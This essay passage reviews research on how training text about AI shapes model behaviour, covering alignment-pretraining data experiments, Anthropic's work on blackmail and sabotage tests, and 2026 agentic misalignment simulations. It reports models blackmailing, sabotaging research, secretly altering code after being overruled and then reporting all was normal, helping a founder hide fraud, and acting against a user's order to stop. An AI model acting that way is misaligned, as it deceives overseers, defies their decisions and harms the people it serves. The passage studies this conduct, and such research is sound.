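The samples showed a polite, honest assistant that was eager to help, but revealed almost nothing about what it wanted or what its life was like. This gap is the void of the title. Joseph Weizenbaum had also written a thin character when he made ELIZA a therapist, and left the users to imagine the rest. In nostalgebraist's account, the model itself has to imagine the rest from whatever it has read about AI, including stories of machines that turn on their makers and the warnings of safety researchers. Nostalgebraist thought the researchers' test scenarios were bad fiction, and that publishing them gave the next generation of models more of it to read.

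The essay offers an interpretation and reports no experiment, but researchers could test its claim. If it is right, a model trained on different writing about AI should play the part differently.

### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues, who credit "the void" as an influence, ran that check in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models' training, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), was nearly the same except for the text about AI.

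The researchers trained one model on ordinary text from the web. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portraits of other intelligent non-humans, which cut about 9 percent of the text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus a large batch of new documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems gave in to a temptation in one batch and behaved well when faced with a similar one in the other. Other language models wrote these documents in many forms, including research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film summaries.

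The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The table shows the percentage of situations in which each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
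|---|---|---|
| The ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Very little | 31 | 22 |
| The ordinary amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| The ordinary amount, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The difference between the columns matters because the new documents covered the same situations as the article questions, with thousands of documents for each one. A low score on those questions could simply reflect training on the answers. The good examples worked just as well on the textbook questions, which none of the documents was written for, so the model had learned something more general. The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions.

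A model picking at random between two answers would choose the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary text came close to that rate, and the one given extra bad examples matched it. Their scores may therefore reflect the lack of a firm preference for good conduct rather than a preference for bad conduct. The model trained on very little text about AI clearly favoured the better action.

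Some of the effects survived post-training, which was the same for all four models. The researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may recognise it more easily when later training discourages it.

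Other researchers had found that training a well-behaved model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The models with good examples were no more resistant to this. They also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. All these models were too weak to carry out a long task, so the experiment measured which action they picked from a list, not what they would do if given access to an email account.

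The results count against Riedl's advice to let the machine read everything and find the common values for itself, because choosing the stories worked very well. Selected text making up 1 percent of the training data had a much larger effect than removing nearly everything else written about AI. Adding the good examples late was almost as effective. After post-training, a model given them only in the last 1 percent of its initial training chose the misaligned action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model given them throughout.

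### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic tried a similar approach on Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Training might have rewarded bad behaviour directly, Claude might have picked it up from training meant to improve its other abilities, or safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

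They came to favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model worked alone with email and other tools. They suggest that Claude, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

One piece of evidence comes from a test in which the model could sabotage medical research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called it something other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The name should make no difference if the sabotage came only from reasoning about goals, but it would matter if safety training had taught the model how a character called Claude behaves and left other AI characters largely unchanged.

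The researchers then had a language model write new stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Training on these stories reduced misbehaviour, even though they were obviously fiction and were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

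Conversations about ethics worked even better, with far less text. The next table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 | about 3 |
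| More examples of that kind | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the fall from 65 to 19 percent, which was for blackmail alone and came from a different experiment. The first two kinds of training in the table differ by only 7 points, even though the examples in the second row showed the model behaving well in situations almost identical to those in the test. Adding the reasons produced most of the improvement.

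In the last row, a person describes a problem, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the model, which faces no temptation itself, gives careful advice. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

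Harrison and Riedl's robot learned from sequences of actions, the kind of lesson that helped Claude least. But Riedl had also pointed out that stories can state what a character thinks, and that point proved more useful.

Passing a test can also reveal little about how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic trained an intermediate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on imitations of the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on.

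### How much to blame on science fiction

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AI characters. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiments support a narrower claim, that training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. Stories about honest machines might have made Claude more honest even if it had learned to blackmail from novels about human blackmailers, so the success of this remedy does not show that science fiction caused the problem.

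The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause, but it removed news, research and ordinary discussion of AI as well as fiction about machines like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tice and colleagues describe the usual training text about AI as ranging from fiction to technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers, so their main comparison can't separate the novelists' influence from that of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The test questions came from writing about AI safety, so they may well have matched that literature more closely than the fiction.

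The same experiment sets a rough limit on how much writing about AI can explain. The model trained on very little of it still chose the misaligned action on 31 percent of the article questions, more than two-thirds of the 45 percent rate for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the misaligned choices therefore had other causes, which might include text about selfish people, plain guessing or the appeal of the action itself.

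Later training mattered at least as much. Anthropic's researchers also added descriptions of tools to their existing exercises in harmless conversation, without changing the requests or adding any stories. The model had no need to use the tools, but misbehaviour in the tests still fell substantially, presumably because the exercises now looked more like the situations in which Claude had been going wrong. If science fiction gave the model a bad example, the developers had not given it a better one for work involving tools.

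Extra bad examples did little harm in the small models, and none that lasted through ordinary post-training, though other ways of adding them did cause lasting harm. Supplying good examples achieved more than removing bad ones, so these results are not a reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. The Royal Society reached a similar conclusion about human readers in 2018, when it called control of public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable" and asked for a wider range of stories instead.

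Yudkowsky's warning against treating fiction as evidence still applies to machines designed from scratch around a goal, like those in his examples. But when a system learns its behaviour partly from what people have written, stories about AI can have a small influence on how it acts.

### Sabotage and obedience in summer 2026

By July 2026, newer models had largely stopped blackmailing people in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misbehaviour, again in simulated workplaces, and found four. Models secretly altered code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled records to influence what happened later, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

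In the simulation about computer code, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment that would stop another model from saying that it withdraws its consent. Its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in the run the researchers describe most fully, it reported that everything had gone normally. One other model made a single secret change, and the remaining ten made none in 200 runs. Many of them stepped in without permission but told the team.

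A model that defies its managers for the sake of another machine resembles the sympathetic androids of *Detroit: Become Human*, or Helena in *R.U.R.*, more than it resembles HAL, who kills to protect himself and his mission. The resemblance may mean nothing, because fiction contains so many kinds of AI that almost anything a model does will match some character. The claim that a model is acting out a story therefore explains little unless somebody can predict which story it will act out.

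In the fraud simulation, the company's founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from the investors. At his request, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent out his misleading figures and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. The model did what its user wanted for too long, rather than rebelling or protecting itself.

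Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted those scenarios to suit particular models. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so raising the possibility of a test does not seem to have made much difference, though the numbers are very small.

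The same fraud simulation sometimes had the opposite result. In another run, GPT-5.5 found stronger evidence against the founder, passed it to the lawyer handling the company's closure, and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Anyone writing stories to train such a model would have to decide how the AI in them should behave at that point. Praising loyalty might encourage the cover-up, while praising conscience might encourage secret interference like Gemini's.
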